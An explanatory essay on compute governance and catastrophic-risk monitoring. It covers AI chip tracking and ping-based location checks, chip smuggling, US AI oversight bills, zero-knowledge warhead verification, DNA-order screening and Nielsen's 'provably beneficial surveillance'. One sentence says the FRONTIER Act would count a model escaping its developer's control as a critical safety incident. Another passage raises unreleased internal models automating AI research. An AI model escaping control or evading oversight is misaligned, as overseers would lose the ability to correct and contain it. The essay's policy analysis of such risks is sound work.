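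The simplest control is a register of who owns each chip and where it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining a central register with technical checks on location. Without those checks, the register would be wrong whenever a buyer lied. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022, but they still reach China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

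Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Estimates of total smuggling are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much goes undetected. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

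A chip seller's count is less reliable than an inspector's. At congressional hearings in early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had been unaware of any diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether he had really "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as he had said earlier in the year (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

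A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip authenticates with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must therefore be within about 100 kilometres, or 150 if part of the route goes through the air at the full speed of light. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without stealing the key.

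Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET assessed five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They found that only physical inspection and this timing method, called ping-based verification, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging did. They still recommend physical inspection as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

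The US semiconductor industry's trade association called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced location verification for cloud companies outside the United States, without giving a start date. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in.

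### What a chip's location leaves out

A chip can be where it is supposed to be while someone in another country uses it over the internet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A chip that does not reply to a location check may be in Shanghai or switched off.

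Somebody has to inspect a data centre to learn what its chips are doing. Inspectors can count the machines, compare the electricity bill with the work the operator has declared, and check who rents the computing power. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that produces the same fingerprints. The inspectors could then check the size of a training run without monitoring it in real time.

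The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering adding to its annual defence bill, would require some way to verify where exported chips are. Inspections, statements from companies and ping-based checks could all qualify. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Laiba Rehman (2026), criticises the version that a House committee approved in March because it calls only for "periodic" inspections. Operators who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

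Rehman also objects to the bill's deadlines. The committee extended the deadline for the first requirements from 180 days to a year, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill passes. But Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks that could be working in about a year.

Supporters and critics of the bill also disagree about who should keep the information. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, says location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The March text, however, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. A central record would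 make missing chips easier to find, but it would also give the government a list of everyone who does large-scale computing abroad. Whoever keeps the records, they would cover machines that most people will never own.

### What happens when training gets cheaper

The chip chokepoint will weaken as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. It would take about 400 chips in five years, which would fit in a large room, and about two in ten years. Better chips would shorten both periods.

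Many proposed rules apply only above some amount of computing power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing of models above such a threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If regulators never lower a threshold, it will eventually miss dangerous models. If they lower it from 100,000 chips to 400, they will have to inspect many universities and ordinary businesses. Monitoring that began with a few companies could spread to thousands of organisations even if no one abused it.

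Cheaper training also helps the largest developers, who can use the same methods on far more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that they will therefore usually discover new capabilities first. If so, regulators who watched the largest data centres would see what smaller groups might be able to do a few years later. Buterin's proposal to temporarily cut computing power depends on using a similar delay to build defences.

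Controls on training chips do much less to limit the use of a finished model. Someone who steals or downloads one can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, and can copy it for almost nothing. The controls therefore protect against new capabilities only until a developer releases a model that has them or someone steals one.

### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Two American proposals from late 2026 would monitor AI developers instead of chips. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to have advanced models tested by independent organisations and then approved before release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since produced a discussion draft. That bill would place government evaluators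 inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act would cover models that a company uses only internally, as well as those it releases. This matters for the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, because a company might automate AI research with a model it never releases. Checks made only at release could miss such a model.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inputs are much easier to measure, but cheaper training would cause the same problem for them.

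*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. In that time, the number of chips needed for a given system would fall about fivefold at the rate assumed above.

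Both bills would open the most important facilities to outsiders without putting ordinary users under surveillance. But evaluators can test only the models they know about. Finding a developer that is abroad or hides a project would require another method, and tracking chips is one of the few that don't involve watching people. Some duties also need not depend on size. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the FRONTIER Act, a third proposal, would count a model's escape from its developer's control as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed.

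The public can judge whether monitoring is narrow only if the rules are public. The Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system for advanced models, but as of mid-October it had not released the framework. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and who has access to it. With a published law, developers and voters would at least know what the government may inspect.

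### Proving a lot while revealing little

Inspection often fails because the owner of a facility has legitimate secrets. An AI company doesn't want to expose its methods to competitors, and a drug company may not want anyone to know which genes it is ordering. Structured transparency means designing a monitoring system so that each party learns only what it is entitled to know. A trained police dog, for example, tells its handler whether a suitcase smells of explosives without revealing anything about the owner's letters or medicines.

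Nuclear disarmament provides a striking example. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the ones it hands over are real. But the country can't let them see the design, because that would help them or others build better weapons. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs. The method is easiest to explain with marbles.

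Suppose the owner has two closed cups, each holding 37 marbles, and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing what it is.

1. The owner prepares two closed buckets and says that each holds exactly enough marbles to bring a cup's total to 100. An honest owner puts 63 in each.
2. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which cup the owner will empty into which bucket.
3. The owner pours in the marbles, and the inspector counts the contents of both buckets.

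Both buckets hold 100. The inspector has evidence that the cups matched, but both sides had agreed on 100 beforehand, so the total does not reveal the number 37.

Suppose one cup is a fake with only 30 marbles. The owner could put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, hoping the fake goes into the second. If the coin falls the other way, the buckets hold 93 and 107, and the inspector knows something is wrong. The owner has an even chance of passing the test once. If they repeat it ten times with new buckets, the chance of passing every time falls to one in 1,024.

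In the real method, warheads take the place of the two cups. One is a reference warhead, which inspectors might choose at random from missiles in service to be confident it is genuine. The other is the warhead the country is offering to dismantle. A beam of neutrons passes through each object to detectors that the owner has preloaded, like the buckets. If the objects match, every detector shows the same total and the inspector sees a blank picture, but if they differ, a pattern appears. A later experiment with arrangements of metal cubes showed that the principle works.

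The method proves only that two objects match. It can't reveal that inspectors chose a fake as the reference warhead, or find warheads in an undeclared tunnel. Cryptography makes inspection more acceptable to the owner, but inspectors still need other ways to find hidden weapons.

A similar approach can keep both the orders and the list of hazards secret in DNA screening. Customers want privacy, and a readable list of the most dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free service that Esvelt helped to set up, divides an order into short pieces and scrambles them with a key split among several servers. It scrambles the list in the same way and looks for matches. The supplier learns whether the order contains something dangerous, but the service does not see the order itself and nobody has to publish the list.

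### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen asks whether someone could design a much broader system on similar principles. The goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", is a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing at least as much freedom and privacy as people have today. He uses "provable" loosely to mean very strong guarantees, based on mathematics where it applies and on equally strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks a mathematical proof is impossible for anything in the real world.

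Nielsen intends this partly as an alternative to "provably safe AI", the hope that developers could prove their systems will behave well. Such proofs help only if everyone who builds superintelligence uses them. He thinks surveillance is better suited to stopping bad actors, because it is more naturally preventive and more naturally a monopoly than computing.

Existing surveillance makes him somewhat optimistic. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet he thinks technology companies and the NSA have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He is also encouraged that most surveillance systems are badly designed, because designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. The systems usually have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives, and often face no real competition.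 The messaging app Signal shows what designers can achieve when they put users first.

The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple can't arrest anyone, its customers can buy another phone, and courts can punish it. A system able to stop mass killers would need police behind it, and nobody could opt out. Nielsen counts surveillance's tendency towards monopoly as an advantage, yet he blames the lack of competition for some of its abuses. Several organisations could share the work, with one collecting the data, another holding the key and a third checking both. But if they all answered to the same government, their separation might offer little protection in a crisis.

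Nielsen does not say how to build the system or exactly what "beneficial" would include, leaving both for later work. He suspects there may be other ways out of a vulnerable world and thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept a regime like Bostrom's. His proposal is a research programme, so a government could not reasonably cite it as evidence that safe mass surveillance already exists.

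A more basic objection is that whoever controls a system can remove its technical limits. A proof may show that the software reports only matches with a certain list, but it can't stop a government from adding to the list. In 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photos uploaded to its cloud for known images of child abuse. The cryptography was designed to keep Apple from learning anything about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Critics replied that governments would demand searches for other material, and that users couldn't tell because the list was secret. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

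Designers can make such changes slower and easier to notice by requiring several independent bodies to approve each addition to a list, or by publishing a fingerprint of the list so that outsiders can see when it changes. The strongest limits come from what the equipment physically can't do. A radiation detector can't listen to conversations, and a ping doesn't reveal what a chip is calculating. A government that wanted more would have to install new equipment, which takes time and which opponents could notice. A freedom tag already records everything, so the government would only have to change the software.

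That is a good reason to prefer narrow sensors to broad ones, even broad ones with excellent software. Narrow sensors do not remove the danger of political capture, since a determined government can still build whatever its legislature and courts allow.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

Bostrom is right that no chokepoint would stop easy nukes, because their ingredients are everywhere. But easy nukes are imaginary, and the main threats that exist or seem likely differ from them in important ways:

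| Threat | What someone could watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Weapons material and the plants that make it | States that refuse inspection |
| Engineered pathogens | DNA orders, dangerous samples and specialised laboratories | Suppliers that don't screen, and machines that make DNA on site |
| Training the most advanced AI | Chips, data centres and developers | Smuggling and cheaper training |
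| Running a copied AI model | Large cloud accounts | Copies on private computers |
| Cyberattacks | Very little | Computers and software are everywhere |

Cyberattacks fit Bostrom's description best. Anyone with a computer and enough skill can attempt one, and AI is reducing the skill required. They can do enormous damage, but defenders can protect against them better than against easy nukes by repairing software, keeping backups and running vital equipment by hand. Ordinary weapons such as knives and vehicles are also widely available, but one attacker can't use them to devastate civilization.

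A copied AI model is the next closest case. If it could cause a catastrophe entirely through a computer, its users would need to buy nothing more, so no supplier could refuse them. Governments would then have to rely on secure software and on controlling the model before its release. But someone who gets only biology advice from a model still has to obtain the materials, so a reliable check on DNA orders becomes more valuable as expert advice gets easier to find.
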